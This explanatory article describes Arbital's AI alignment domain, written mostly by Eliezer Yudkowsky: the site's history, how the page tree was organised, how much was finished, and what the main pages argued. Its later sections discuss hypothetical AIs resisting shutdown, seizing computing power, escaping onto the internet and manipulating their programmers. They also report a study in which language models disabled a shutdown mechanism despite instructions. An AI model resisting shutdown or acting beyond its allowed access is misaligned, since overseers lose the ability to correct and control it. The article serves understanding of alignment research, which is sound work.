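# The structure and scope of Arbital's AI alignment domain

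## What was Arbital's AI alignment domain, and whom was it written for?

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, and its AI alignment domain covered how to build very capable AI systems so that running them turns out well. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the domain between 2015 and 2017, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2016) wrote in its August strategy update that its main goal since 2013 had been technical progress on AI alignment. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that the institute had seven research fellows and assistant fellows by March 2017.

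Yudkowsky took the idea for the site to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, in the summer of 2014. Andreev said no, changed his mind in January 2015, and wrote the code while Yudkowsky decided what the product should do. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined them in the spring of 2016.

*Eliezer's vision for Arbital* gives Yudkowsky's own case for the site. He argued that people can use Wikipedia to look up the population of Melbourne, but its articles on Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in) leave an ordinary reader stuck at the equations. A good explanation for a programmer is too hard for a high-school student, and one written for the student would bore a mathematician. He thought Wikipedia couldn't carry several versions of each article because people find its articles by searching for the obvious name, and the extra versions would make the site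 hard to navigate. Arbital would keep the versions together and direct each reader to a suitable one. He imagined someone stuck on a page pressing a button marked "Plot a learning path to this concept". His larger, longer-term ambition was a place where each online argument would happen once, with its branches recorded and some sign of who believed what.

The founders most wanted to explain AI safety. But they thought a site made up mainly of Yudkowsky's pages on it would not be widely used or accepted, so they led with mathematics and came to describe Arbital as the place for "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations". Few people wrote them, and the team then tried online debate. In 2017 Andreev reported in *What's up with Arbital?* that neither had worked: too few people would spend the time to write good explanations, debate was a very complicated problem, and the team had disagreed about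 how to approach it. The project ended that year.

Alignment was the exception. Yudkowsky was still writing about it on the site in 2017 and, according to Andreev, relied heavily on the site's special features. The team behind LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, estimates in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) that he wrote roughly a quarter of a million words for the site, mostly on subjects related to alignment. In *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), the team also names Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among the other contributors.

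### How the pages worked

In Arbital's usage, a domain is a subject area with its own top page and the pages filed beneath it. Authors built the hierarchy by making one page the child of another. In *Arbital features*, Andreev (2015) described this as the strongest kind of connection between pages, implying that the child was a critical component of the parent. For example, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are children of arithmetic. A chapter would be a child of its textbook's page, whereas a review of the textbook would only have a tag pointing to that page. A child could have several parents but usually had one.

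Other features dealt with the reader's background. Authors used "requisites" to list the topics readers needed to know before reading a page. Readers could mark a page as understood, and the site saved this and checked it against the requirements of other pages. A reader who didn't meet a page's requirements might find a "lens" helpful. This was an alternative version of the page, on its own tab, that covered the same concept from another angle or with lighter requirements. Hovering over a link showed a summary of the linked page, so readers could check an unfamiliar term without leaving the text.

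Arbital pages could have several versions, called lenses, for different kinds of reader, so authors had to decide whom each one was for. Arbital's guide to lenses told them to aim a page's primary lens at the people most likely to open it, which meant jargon and notation for a concept such as the partially ordered set and plainer words for addition. In an example from the alignment domain, a reader gets lost on the page about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. The guide suggests switching to a simpler lens, if there is one, to get the gist before deciding whether to learn the requirements. Someone had to write each lens, though, and for alignment that was mostly Yudkowsky.

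### The field and its name

Arbital's *AI alignment*, the top page of the domain, defines the subject as the whole problem of building advanced AI systems so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Yudkowsky (2015) created the page in March of that year and last updated it in January 2017. He deliberately used "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate, so people who disagree with him about which outcomes are good can still accept the definition.

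The definition is also broad enough to cover the whole research field around the problem, including the debate over how quickly an AI might gain capability once it passes certain thresholds, which is a question of forecasting rather than design. Yudkowsky used "value alignment problem", a term he credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for the narrower problem of matching an AI's preferences to human ones, possibly in some idealised form. He called this the primary subproblem of the field.

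The two names were not always so distinct. In the page's revision history, which LessWrong preserves, an older opening introduces the field as "Value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory", the study of how to develop a highly advanced AI so that running it has good real-world outcomes. A later edit replaced this with the "alignment problem for advanced agents" or "AI alignment", and "value alignment" became the name of one part of the field. The history gives no reason for the change, but quite likely Yudkowsky didn't want to name the whole field after one subproblem, since he defined the field to include much besides values. The change was incomplete, and "Value alignment theory", or VAT, remains in the titles of the glossary and of the page on the field's researchers, where readers can take it as the old name for AI alignment.

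Yudkowsky rejected two rival names. He compared alignment to pointing a rocket somewhere once you have built it, and "control problem" sounded adversarial to him, as if the rocket already pointed the wrong way and its builders had to wrestle with it. He thought "AI safety" understated how much alignment is part of building an advanced AI. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up, he argued, and likewise nobody should build a powerful AI first and then look for a way to get good results from it.

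That claim is as much about engineering as about words, and the top page gives little argument for it. If alignment is part of building advanced AI, then the people who build AI most need to learn it, and one might expect the domain to be written for them first.

### What Yudkowsky and his colleagues said about readers

Most statements about audience concern Arbital as a whole rather than its AI alignment domain. *Eliezer's vision for Arbital* promises to help anyone who wants to understand something. Its examples are Bayes' rule, population genetics and a policy for central banks, none of them about AI. According to the LessWrong team, mathematicians were an initial target market.

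In an August 2016 post, MIRI announced that Yudkowsky would split his time between research and expository writing about alignment theory. In a post the following March, MIRI reported that it had a large amount of content ready for what it called "AGI alignment overviews" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a person's) and was starting an edit that it expected to be rather long. Neither post mentions Arbital, but in the discussion under *What's up with Arbital?*, someone asked how Yudkowsky's work on the site related to MIRI. The reply pointed to the March post and described explaining "why people still don't get AI safety" as a very important task to which Yudkowsky was particularly well suited. This suggests that the writing was for people who did not yet understand the problem, a broad group that could include both academics and students. MIRI listed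 workshops for academic audiences and technical papers as separate priorities, so the overviews were not its only means of reaching researchers.

Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem* is more specifically for would-be researchers. Its one-line description, as given in *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital*, addresses people new to the theory, people who want to work on it, and people who have worked on it for years. The page warns them against looking for a single idea that solves everything. It advises them to look over the standard difficulties first, then pick one subproblem and contribute something nonobvious, stated crisply enough that somebody could refute it today instead of in twenty years. Finding a flaw in an existing proposal may be even better. Most proposals in the field fail, so a critic who assumes that a proposal is flawed is probably right, unlike someone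 who assumes they have found a total solution.

One commenter thought this might suit a random person discussing the subject on LessWrong but was wrong for "a random ML researcher encountering the topic for the first time", even one with mistaken ideas. The commenter objected partly because the tone risked seeming condescending. Arbital's format made that worse, because pages appeared without an author's name, as if they were the consensus, and readers could direct their annoyance only at Arbital.

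The other, more fundamental part was that telling outsiders to choose a subproblem assumes they accept the existing list of subproblems. The commenter suggested imagining people who think of AI safety in terms of robots that injure, offend or steal. You tell them they need a better account of logical uncertainty (roughly, how to reason about mathematical statements whose truth you have not yet worked out), and lay out a long agenda to show why. They reply that you should start with a subproblem, like preventing robots from physically injuring people.

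The page's author conceded that the page was "problematic in present form" and was trying too hard to rescue people who try to "solve the whole problem in 15 seconds using one simple trick", a group that unfortunately included some prestigious people. The author had made a couple of edits so that the text would seem to address only outright cranks, and asked what the commenter would do about such people instead. So the author had a much narrower audience in mind than the page's description, which addresses everyone from novices to veterans, and was not writing for machine learning researchers as a group.

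According to the same reply, by June 2016 Arbital's team had set debate features aside to concentrate on explanation, which suits knowledge that already exists. The site presented itself publicly as a place for mathematics because mathematics is less controversial. For contested subjects, the author could only apologise and offer to have different people write different pages, with courteous links between opposing views. Alignment was highly contested, so a tool for explaining settled knowledge offered little to readers who doubted the framework.

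### What the pages imply

On the top page, Yudkowsky wrote that no good introductory article or survey existed, and suggested that complete newcomers consider *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's popular book on machines that surpass human intelligence. An earlier version of the page stated more bluntly that introductory articles "don't exist yet" and made the same recommendation.

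For people prepared to study, Yudkowsky had more to offer, but he hid it. The page's source contains an outline that he had marked as a comment, so that it did not show on Arbital. Under "Supporting knowledge" Yudkowsky recommended starting with Arbital's own introductions to probability theory and decision theory, in particular these two topics:

- priors and belief revision, meaning the probabilities one starts from and how evidence should change them;
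- the coherence arguments for expected utility, which aim to show that an agent whose choices do not work against each other will act as though it were weighing outcomes by probability and value.

For readers with time for a textbook, Yudkowsky also recommended *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, to gain general familiarity with AI. A capable undergraduate could manage all of this reading, but it amounts to a course of study. He was writing here for someone who was willing to spend time learning the field and might not yet know the basics. In a comment that shows no reply, a similar reader asked whether someone with some idea of the subject should begin with Bostrom or with *The AI-Foom Debate*, an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might take off.

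The vocabulary pages suggest an audience already taking part in the discussion. Arbital's *Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)* instructs authors to create a page for the special meaning of any term that could pass for ordinary English, such as "value" or "utility function", and to link to it. These pages are for "somebody wondering what that word is taken to mean", presumably a reader partway through another page.

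A companion page on linguistic conventions goes further by separating what an AI's programmers said they wanted, what they meant, what they should want, what preferences the AI explicitly represents, and what running the AI tends to bring about. It uses "value" for what the programmers should want, and "utility" without implying approval. For a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that cares only about paperclips, an outcome has higher utility if it contains more paperclips. Few casual readers need distinctions this fine, but they matter to people who argue about designs and keep misunderstanding each other.

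Some topics have versions for readers at different levels. Arbital's index credits Yudkowsky with both a main page and an introduction on mindcrime, the danger that an AI's detailed models of people might be conscious and suffer. The ontology identification problem, which is how to tie an AI's goals to its picture of the world when nobody knows in advance what that picture will look like, also has an extra page, but it is a technical tutorial rather than an easier introduction. An introductory dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that needs unlimited computing power, is for "the unfamiliar reader who isn't bad at math". Separate requisite pages cover the ability to read algebra, calculus or symbolic logic without slowing down. Yudkowsky was clearly thinking about readers of different abilities, though even his easier versions assume a reader comfortable with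 abstract argument.

Some later evidence of how the pages read comes from 2025, when the LessWrong team picked out the best of Arbital and paid test readers to review its choices. The team put the ontology identification problem and two of the pages on making an AI accept correction or shutdown in a second tier, as less accessible or of less general interest than the first. The first tier has pages on the orthogonality thesis and mindcrime, and an economics page with its intended readers in the title, *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment*. Yudkowsky's top page on alignment isn't labeled as being for people who build AI, although by his argument about bridges the subject is part of their job.

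## How were the pages arranged, and how much was finished?

The top page of the AI alignment domain had a short definition of the field, followed by a long list of links to child pages. Many of those pages had child pages too, and this tree was the main overview of the domain. There were two other overviews, a hand-made list of subjects on a separate page and an outline that Yudkowsky hid in the top page's source. All three covered many of the same subjects but grouped them differently, and none covered everything.

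### The page tree

The top page on Arbital has 46 direct children. Twenty of them have further pages beneath them and 26 have none. The whole tree contains about 200 different pages. Arbital listed the 46 in no obvious order, but they fall roughly into eight groups:

| Subject | Direct children | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety aims and expected difficulties | 9 | Advanced safety; Corrigibility; Patch resistance |
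| Reference and housekeeping | 9 | Glossary; Researchers in value alignment theory; VAT playpen |
| Values and goals | 8 | Value; Complexity of value; Value identification problem |
| What advanced agents are like | 7 | Theory of (advanced) agents; Vingean reflection |
| Training methods | 4 | Informed oversight; Reliable prediction |
| Types of AI | 3 | Strategic AGI typology; Task-directed AGI |
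| Strategy and politics | 3 | Value achievement dilemma; AI arms races |
| Philosophy and consciousness | 3 | Executable philosophy; Mindcrime |

The domain was less tidy than this suggests, because the 46 pages differ widely in scope. "Advanced safety" has 11 children, including pages on research method and on ways that a safety measure can fail. "Theory of (advanced) agents" has only three, but they lead to more than thirty other pages. "Natural language understanding of 'right' will yield normativity" is on the same level but covers a single idea, that one might simply tell an advanced AI to do the right thing. "AI arms races", whose one-line description is "AI arms races are bad", is also on this level.

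The "VAT playpen", which uses the field's old name, is also there. Its description doesn't tell an outsider what it was for, but Arbital's *By Likes*, an index of the site's pages, includes a general playpen where people could test features, and this was presumably the domain's own version. A page's height in the tree is a poor guide to its importance, since readers could reach the VAT playpen in one click but needed two to reach the orthogonality thesis, one of the domain's central claims.

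### Following one branch

Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* is a good example of how the tree worked because it is short and has only one parent. It describes an AI that would not model some chosen part of reality, and asks how you would build one that was very good at predicting everything else in the world but neither knew nor wanted to know what was in your basement. This is difficult because most facts are linked to many others, so an AI trying to predict the rest of the world might develop something that functions as a model of the basement.

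The parent of "Epistemic exclusion" is "Task-directed AGI", a page about an AI that carries out a series of limited orders from people instead of pursuing long-term goals by itself. A reader could click on "Task-directed AGI" from the top page and find "Epistemic exclusion" among its 14 child pages.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* has two parents, the top page and "Strategic AGI typology", so there was also a longer route to it through the typology. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* covers classes of advanced AI broad enough to correspond to different strategic scenarios. Task-directed AGI belongs there as one of four child pages, alongside autonomous AGI, oracles (systems that only answer questions) and AIs that don't improve themselves. Task-directed AGI also raises many research problems of its own, such as how to keep an AI's side effects small, which is a good reason to put it directly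 under the top page.

The full tree on Arbital repeats a branch under each of its parents. "Task-directed AGI" therefore appears twice with all its children, and "Epistemic exclusion" appears twice despite having one parent. Further down, the page on the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, a machine that would tell people only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory, appears five times. It has two parents, "Oracle" and "Boxed AI". Both are children of "Task-directed AGI", which itself appears twice, so this accounts for four appearances. "Oracle" is also a direct child of the typology, which adds the fifth.

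Filing a page in two places makes sense, since readers comparing types of AI and readers looking for research problems should both be able to find it. But it made the tree hard to read from top to bottom. When LessWrong copied the tree in 2025, it removed some of the repeated entries.

### The subject list and the hidden outline

Arbital's *List* is the hand-made page of value-alignment subjects. It starts with safety for advanced agents and foreseen difficulties, then covers agent theory, value theory, larger research agendas and strategy. Many entries are only a few words long. One has a question mark as its last option, and another seems to be a task for a colleague ("Benja: Investigate multi-level representation of DBNs"). The final heading, "(To classify)", has nothing under it.

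The list also includes much about the research community that never got a place in the tree. Under "Academic inadequacy", the author complained that work on AI "ethics" had more prestige and was easier to publish, but neglected the technical problems that would take longest to solve. The author also thought that most potential funders could not judge what technical work might be useful in ten years, and that many might not trust MIRI to tell them. Under "Noise problems", the author added that naive technical research made the problems look easier than they were and drew talent and money away from the hard ones. These are opinions about a small field in the mid-2010s, and read more like notes for an argument than a table of contents.

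The outline in the top page's source is much neater. In the copy of Arbital that preserves the hidden text, it has 42 entries under nine headings, following the advice on background reading:

- The key terms are advanced agent, value, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.
- The key factual propositions include the orthogonality thesis, the complexity of human values and the difficulty of alignment.
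- The basic principles that Yudkowsky advocated include the minimality principle, which is that the first AGI should use as little dangerous thinking as possible to do its job. Another is to treat human monitoring as expensive, unreliable and fragile.
- His advocated methodology has two parts, a generalised security mindset and the attempt to foresee difficulties.
- His design principles include corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let its developers correct it or shut it down), conservatism and transparency.
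- The last four headings cover research: current areas, open problems, partially solved problems and future work.

The outline separates what Yudkowsky thought was true from what he thought people should do, while the tree mixes the two. Someone could accept all his factual claims, including the orthogonality thesis, but reject the minimality principle because they prefer another strategy. The outline also gives some idea of how far research had got. Yudkowsky counted interruptibility (making sure an AI does not learn to prevent interruptions) as partially solved for one simple kind of learning system, and listed environmental goals (getting an AI to care about the world and not just its own sensory input) under open problems.

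Epistemic exclusion appears in a different place in each of the three maps. The tree puts it under task-directed AGI, the type of AI it might help people build. The subject list puts "Epistemic exclusion of distant SIs" under security against other superintelligences, because they would find it harder to influence an AI that never modelled them. The outline lists it as an open problem. All three placements are reasonable, but no single hierarchy could have shown them all.

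### Had the hierarchy failed?

Arbital's developers noticed that the subject list was awkward on a site built around a hierarchy. Someone wrote beneath it, "Ideally we shouldn't have pages like this," because it meant that "the hierarchy feature failed". The comments no longer show their authors' names, but this one was evidently by Alexei Andreev, since a later commenter found the page helpful and asked "Alexei" whether his theory implied otherwise.

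The list's author replied that readers would often still need introductory pages to walk them through the hierarchy in English, but that this page had been "whipped up" at a research retreat, partly with the idea of filling in the entries as Arbital pages. Andreev agreed that something like it should exist, but thought Arbital should generate it automatically and that they were stuck doing it by hand until it did. According to another comment, expanding all the children on the top page did something similar, "but not quite as clean".

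Andreev had a point about the entries that already had pages, but many others were plans for pages nobody had written. Software can't list those, so the team needed a hand-made list of them however well the hierarchy worked.

Readers also had trouble knowing where to begin. Under Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, one reader wrote that, as with "the sequences", Yudkowsky's earlier essays on LessWrong, they were "quite confused about what order to read things in". The reader had settled on following the subject list, which its author had put together at a retreat and which Andreev thought should be unnecessary.

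The subject list was not reliable. An early version of the top page, preserved in the revision history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, directed newcomers to the list or to the child pages. The final version still links to the list but describes it as "not up-to-date". The list omits the ontology identification problem, for instance, although the page tree has two pages on it. Someone also proposed two additions to the list's section on value theory, citing an article from November 2016, but neither appears there.

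In principle, Arbital could generate a reading order automatically. According to its guide to paths, the software took the topics a user wanted to learn, removed those the user already knew, and looked for a page that taught each remaining topic. This relied on authors to record what every page required and taught. The parent-child hierarchy did not supply this information, since a child page might be easier than its parent or need knowledge from a different branch. In *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, however, the LessWrong team describes the alignment articles as wiki pages with "no set reading order".

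### How much was finished?

The LessWrong team estimates that Yudkowsky wrote a quarter of a million words on Arbital, enough to fill two or three ordinary books. The writing was uneven, and some apparent gaps are more serious than others.

The largest gap was at the top, where the domain lacked the introductory article that Yudkowsky said the whole field was missing. The hidden outline begins with the heading "Overview" and was probably the start of an introduction. Only its advice on background reading is in full sentences, and almost everything else is a list of terms. Yudkowsky had kept the outline from readers, but it shows as ordinary text in the copy of Arbital's top page that LessWrong later imported. The domain did have some introductory writing on other pages. "The rocket alignment problem", for example, imagines people talking about space travel the way they talk about AI.

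Lower down, many entries on the subject list seem to have no page but actually have one under another name, so it is easy to overcount the missing pages. "Weak optimization" corresponds to "Mild optimization" in the tree, and "Mindblind AI" closely matches "Behaviorist genie", an AI whose makers forbid it to model minds in much detail. The list's question about whether knowing what set theory can prove would save the world became the page on the provability oracle.

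Arbital also covered subjects outside the alignment tree. *By Likes* includes logical decision theory and Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, neither of which is in the tree. LessWrong added a set of decision theory articles when it made its copy.

Even after these checks, some topics have no page of their own in the tree. The list includes two of them, tripwires, which would shut an AI down at signs of trouble, and honeypots, which would tempt it to misbehave while people watched. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method for an AI to learn a person's goals by working with them, also has no page, although it comes first among the current research areas in Yudkowsky's outline.

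Arbital had a system for marking unfinished pages, but it can't settle how much of the alignment domain was finished. The quality scale ran from "Stub" and "Start" through C-, B- and A-Class to "Featured", with a separate "Placeholder" tag for empty pages that existed only to hold the structure together. Anyone could apply the lowest tags, but only trusted editors, moderators or the Arbital team could apply the higher ones. One contributor worried that low ratings would make lists and formal definitions look permanently unfinished, even when they served their purpose. The alignment domain has many pages of that sort. *Strategic AGI typology* (Yudkowsky, 2015), last edited on 30 December of that year, is a single paragraph that introduces four child pages and needs little more.

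A missing description also doesn't show that a page was empty. The tree lists nine pages by title alone, including "Mindcrime: Introduction", but *By Likes* shows the opening lines of that page.

Notes that authors left in the text are the most direct evidence of how much was finished. "Advanced agent properties", which is about the abilities that make an AI powerful enough to need alignment, ends with a section marked "(Work in progress) fill out". The section lists more than twenty abilities, from social manipulation to code modification, without explaining them, though Yudkowsky had already discussed several of them higher up the page. He had not done the task in the last item, which was to write out a set of dangerous scenarios and connect them to the abilities that would make them possible. The page does link abilities to dangers, such as an AI's understanding of human psychology to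 its ability to manipulate its programmers, but mostly in a line or two.

Links were unfinished too, at least for a while. A reader of the same page guessed that the brackets in the text were "future-hyperlinks". A commenter there searched Google for "Vingean unpredictability" and pieced together a meaning from the abstract of a MIRI paper. The tree now has a page called "Vingean uncertainty" on what seems to be the same idea, so Yudkowsky probably filled that gap later. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Arbital's writers typically linked to nonexistent pages on purpose, to tell readers that an explanation was still to come.

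The gaps in Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* matter more to its argument. The page defends predicting problems with advanced AI before they appear. In place of examples, the author left a reminder to "try to pick 3 cases that illustrate the point in different ways". This is a small loss, since other pages have plenty of cases. But the page's main reply to critics is that people really are far too optimistic about making AI friendly and have expressed that optimism on the record. There the author wrote "find 3 prestigious examples" and never added them, so a sceptical reader has no way to check the claim.

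Some of the domain's pages are unfinished, and some that seem complete describe unfinished research. "Epistemic exclusion" reads as a complete page, with a definition, some examples and a reason to think that a partial solution might be enough. But it also states that nobody had investigated how to make the exclusion last if the AI modified itself.

### The 2025 import

By early 2025 Arbital loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could register or log in. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the old relationships between pages, the prerequisites and the learning paths were imported in limited, read-only forms. New pages can't use them, so the tree has stopped growing. LessWrong's index of concepts lists the pages readers like most first.

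The team invited people to improve stubs and other incomplete pages, but set a higher standard for changes to good pages written in a single author's voice. This protects Yudkowsky's best writing from clumsy edits, but it also makes others less likely to complete what he left unfinished.

The team published its reading list on 20 February 2025. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* explains that the team first selected about twenty pages it found most engaging and valuable, then ordered them by its own taste and test readers' feedback. The team wanted to put the "Top Hits" first without leaving out anything important that readers would need along the way. The published list has 38 entries, 19 in each of two tiers.

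Of the 38 entries, 31 are in the alignment tree. The other seven are two pages on Bayesian reasoning, three on pure mathematics, the economics FAQ, and Yudkowsky's explanation of Arbital. One alignment entry covers two pages and "Advanced agent properties" appears twice, so the 31 entries still cover 31 different pages, about one in six of those in the tree. Nine of these pages come from the branch on the theory of agents and seven from "Advanced safety".

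The order mostly doesn't follow the tree. "Hard problem of corrigibility" is fifth, ten places ahead of its parent page, "Corrigibility". "Advanced agent properties" first appears at number 13, after three of its children. The team also included unfinished pages. It put "Advanced agent properties" in both the first tier, for pages that are "a good reading experience", and the second, which it describes as high in effort and quality. "Methodology of foreseeable difficulties" is also in the second tier.

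The LessWrong team states in a footnote that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection or its order, although MIRI helped with the import. The list is good evidence of what the team and its test readers valued in 2025. The hidden outline is a better source for Yudkowsky's view of what was central, even though he never finished it.

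## What did the main pages say about advanced agents, value alignment and research method?

Yudkowsky's case for working on alignment starts from claims about what very capable AIs would be like. If he is right that they could have almost any goal and would pursue it forcefully, it is very important to give them good goals, which is the subject of the pages on value. If some dangers appear only once an AI is too capable to correct, people have to find those dangers before then, and the pages on method are about how to do that.

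### Goals and intelligence

Arbital's *Theory of (advanced) agents* begins with the claim that people could build powerful AIs in so many ways that only very weak statements are likely to hold for all of them. Theorists can still argue that an AI with one feature will also have another, and challenge claims that the second will appear without the first. The page's three child pages cover the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and advanced agent properties.

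The orthogonality thesis is an answer to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out what is right and do it. If the thesis is true, someone could in principle build a brilliant AI that cared only about paperclips. One argument for the thesis, from a page below it in Arbital's tree, is that pursuing something as a means is hardly more difficult than pursuing it for its own sake. Getting milk from the refrigerator takes much the same skill whether you want to drink the milk or simply like getting it.

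Arbital let readers vote on how probable a claim was, and Yudkowsky was among those who gave the thesis 99%. Christiano (2015) thought that was much too high. He granted that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but thought it less clear that real machines, with limited resources, could pursue every goal equally efficiently. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could exist that was, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as good at technology. Christiano replied that 99% was too high even if the maximizer only had to be half as efficient, though he would call that version "very likely". He could imagine the thesis failing, for example, if superintelligences could optimise only something like an internal reward, and not a goal in the outside world.

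His doubts were not reassuring, because he thought that if powerful AIs could not pursue some goal efficiently, that goal was more likely to be human values than paperclips. He also estimated the effect of a small handicap. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world and the more productive one wins. If productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two (a lognormal distribution), a project with a 5% disadvantage still wins about 48% of the time. Allowing for his other views, he put the loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He worried more that sloppy reasoning would lead people to judge one approach to AI 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

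Instrumental convergence is the claim that some strategies, such as acquiring computing power or raw materials, help with most goals. A paperclip maximizer could use more computers, and so could an AI looking for a cancer cure. According to Arbital, we can expect advanced AIs to adopt such strategies "by default, unless averted". This is a stronger claim, because useful strategies aren't always adopted. Money would help most people with most of their plans, yet many never try hard to get rich. An AI would adopt a strategy because it is useful only if the AI noticed this and chose its actions for their results, so the prediction depends on the AI's abilities.

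### When is an AI advanced?

Yudkowsky gave two characteristics of a sufficiently advanced AI on Arbital's main page about the subject: special safety methods become relevant to it, and it can be decisive in large-scale events. Kenzi Amodei, a reader, asked whether an AI needed both, since either seemed enough. The final text allows that some abilities may bring about only one of the two.

Yudkowsky offered no strict definition of an advanced agent because an AI could become powerful in many ways. One might learn new subjects for itself, while another might understand people well enough to manipulate them. He also wanted to avoid arguments about the word "intelligent". If a philosophy student "proves" that a machine can never be truly intelligent, Yudkowsky suggested replying that this hardly matters once the machine is building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star to capture its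 energy. Amodei guessed that Yudkowsky also worried a mathematical definition might lead people to take precautions too late, but pointed out that a list of sufficient conditions would avoid this. Yudkowsky's long list of properties is close to such a list.

Some properties on Arbital's list have absolute thresholds, which do not depend on how capable people are. Examples are whether an AI knows that it runs on a computer, and whether it can program or improve itself. Other thresholds are relative to human ability. An AI is "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain if people cannot think of everything it might do there. This is impossible in tic-tac-toe, where people can explore every position, but an early version of the page gave the Go program AlphaGo as an example because its moves had puzzled human champions. In the strong form, people might not recognise the AI's solution even if they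 saw it in advance, just as an 11th-century reader might not recognise what the blueprint for an air conditioner would do.

Speed relative to people can also matter, if an AI gains abilities faster than they can respond. But an AI could cross several of the absolute thresholds while still being worse than people at most things, so the off-switch example does not require a superintelligence.

### The off-switch

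One of the two abilities in the example is consequentialism, which means choosing actions by their expected consequences. Yudkowsky described it as searching for an X that makes P(Y|X) high, where X is something the AI can choose, Y is its goal, and P(Y|X) is the probability of Y given X. Other things being equal, an AI that does this will use whatever convergent strategies its search can reach. If more computing power makes Y more likely, plans for getting it will score well, even if nobody programmed the AI to seek it. If the programmers forbid one such plan, the search may settle on the most similar plan that they did not forbid.

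How far the search reaches depends on which domains the AI can connect. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky compared the narrow AIs of the time, which could play chess, Go or Atari games, to the bee and the beaver. He contrasted them with an AI that makes its own memory hardware imitate a cellphone signal, gets onto the internet and finds more computers to run on. That AI would have to connect electronics, phones and internet security, and foresee that people would try to stop it if they noticed. He called this ability cross-domain consequentialism.

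The other ability is big-picture strategic awareness. An AI that has it knows that it is a computer with an off-switch, and that it is less likely to reach its goals if someone presses the switch. A cross-domain consequentialist can act on that knowledge, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if it has no fear of death. For example, an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch any once it is off. Arbital's shutdown problem is the question of how to build an AI that lets people shut it down even though this interferes with its goals. The problem is under corrigibility in the tree, but it arises from the theory of agents. Orthogonality means that the AI might have almost any goal, and convergence means that staying on would usually help it reach that goal.

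Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a shorter version of the example. He wrote there that people probably need not worry about resistance until an AI knows both that it has an off-switch and that being switched off would keep it from achieving its other goals. General intelligence counts as an advanced property partly because an AI that learns about many subjects might learn these two facts along the way. A rough grasp of them could be enough. On Arbital's main page, he wrote that an AI might understand its programmers' power over it before it understood cellphones or internet security, in which case it would have a motive to resist before it was much good at resisting.

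He also wrote there, in about 2016 or 2017, that "current machine learning algorithms are nowhere near the point" of resisting an off-switch. This was out of date by 2025, when the research group Palisade found that several leading language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even after being told to leave it alone. Palisade's fuller account in 2026 showed that the rate varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions, so it is hard to say how far the models were reasoning as Yudkowsky imagined.

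### Which goals?

If capable AIs will resist changes to their goals, their makers have good reason to get the goals right the first time. Arbital uses "value", like "good" in the definition of the field, as a placeholder. "Value" stands for whatever the speaker wants for the future of intelligent life. Someone who cares only about happiness can use the word, and so can someone who prefers the philosopher William Frankena's much longer list, which includes life, health, truth and knowledge.

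Several page titles contain the word "value" and are easy to confuse. The value alignment problem is how to build an advanced AI with the right values. Value identification is about specifying a goal so that the AI ends up with the one you meant. For instance, if you want an AI to cure cancer and you show it healthy patients through a webcam, it receives only a pattern of pixels, and you somehow have to give it a goal about the patients instead of the pixels.

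Value achievement is the much wider question of how intelligent life from Earth can realise most of its potential, "whether by AI or otherwise". Arbital's pages on it cover the extra development time that alignment would need and the temptation for an AI's owners to declare themselves "God-Emperor". A team could solve the value alignment problem and still fail at value achievement if a less careful team finished first or if its own leaders abused the AI.

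Arbital's page on the complexity of value claims that there is no short description of what people want. If there were one, value identification would be fairly easy. An AI with the goal of making people happy might fill the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy, and one with the goal of producing smiles might make tiny molecular smiley faces. According to Arbital, people overlook such outcomes because our brains automatically search for ways of producing smiles that we would like. Most of the complexity is in the difference between the normal, good version of a task and the weird one, but people may think they can just tell the AI to do the normal version because goodness feels like a simple property.

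Arbital's position was that nobody knew a simple rule for inferring people's true values from observations of them, or even for inferring a good target for an AI that carries out limited tasks. Some critics have since argued that large language models picked up common sense far more easily than Yudkowsky's circle had led people to expect. Defenders of the older arguments answer that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values.

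The pages offer some support to both. One page is about how to convey the concept "strawberry" to an AI so that it doesn't bring a plastic one. That is at least partly a problem of understanding, which today's models handle well. In the cancer example, however, an AI could know exactly what a healthy patient is and still have a goal about pixels.

The pages on preference frameworks, under the value alignment problem in the tree, are about the form an AI's goals should take. A preference framework is whatever an agent uses to compare its preferences. The simplest is a fixed utility function, which gives each outcome a score. A more complicated one might switch from one utility function to another when somebody presses a button, so that the AI works on its task before the press and tries to shut down after it. But if the AI expects a higher score under one function than the other, it has a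 reason to press the button itself or to keep people away from it. Arbital has a separate page on how to make the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses it.

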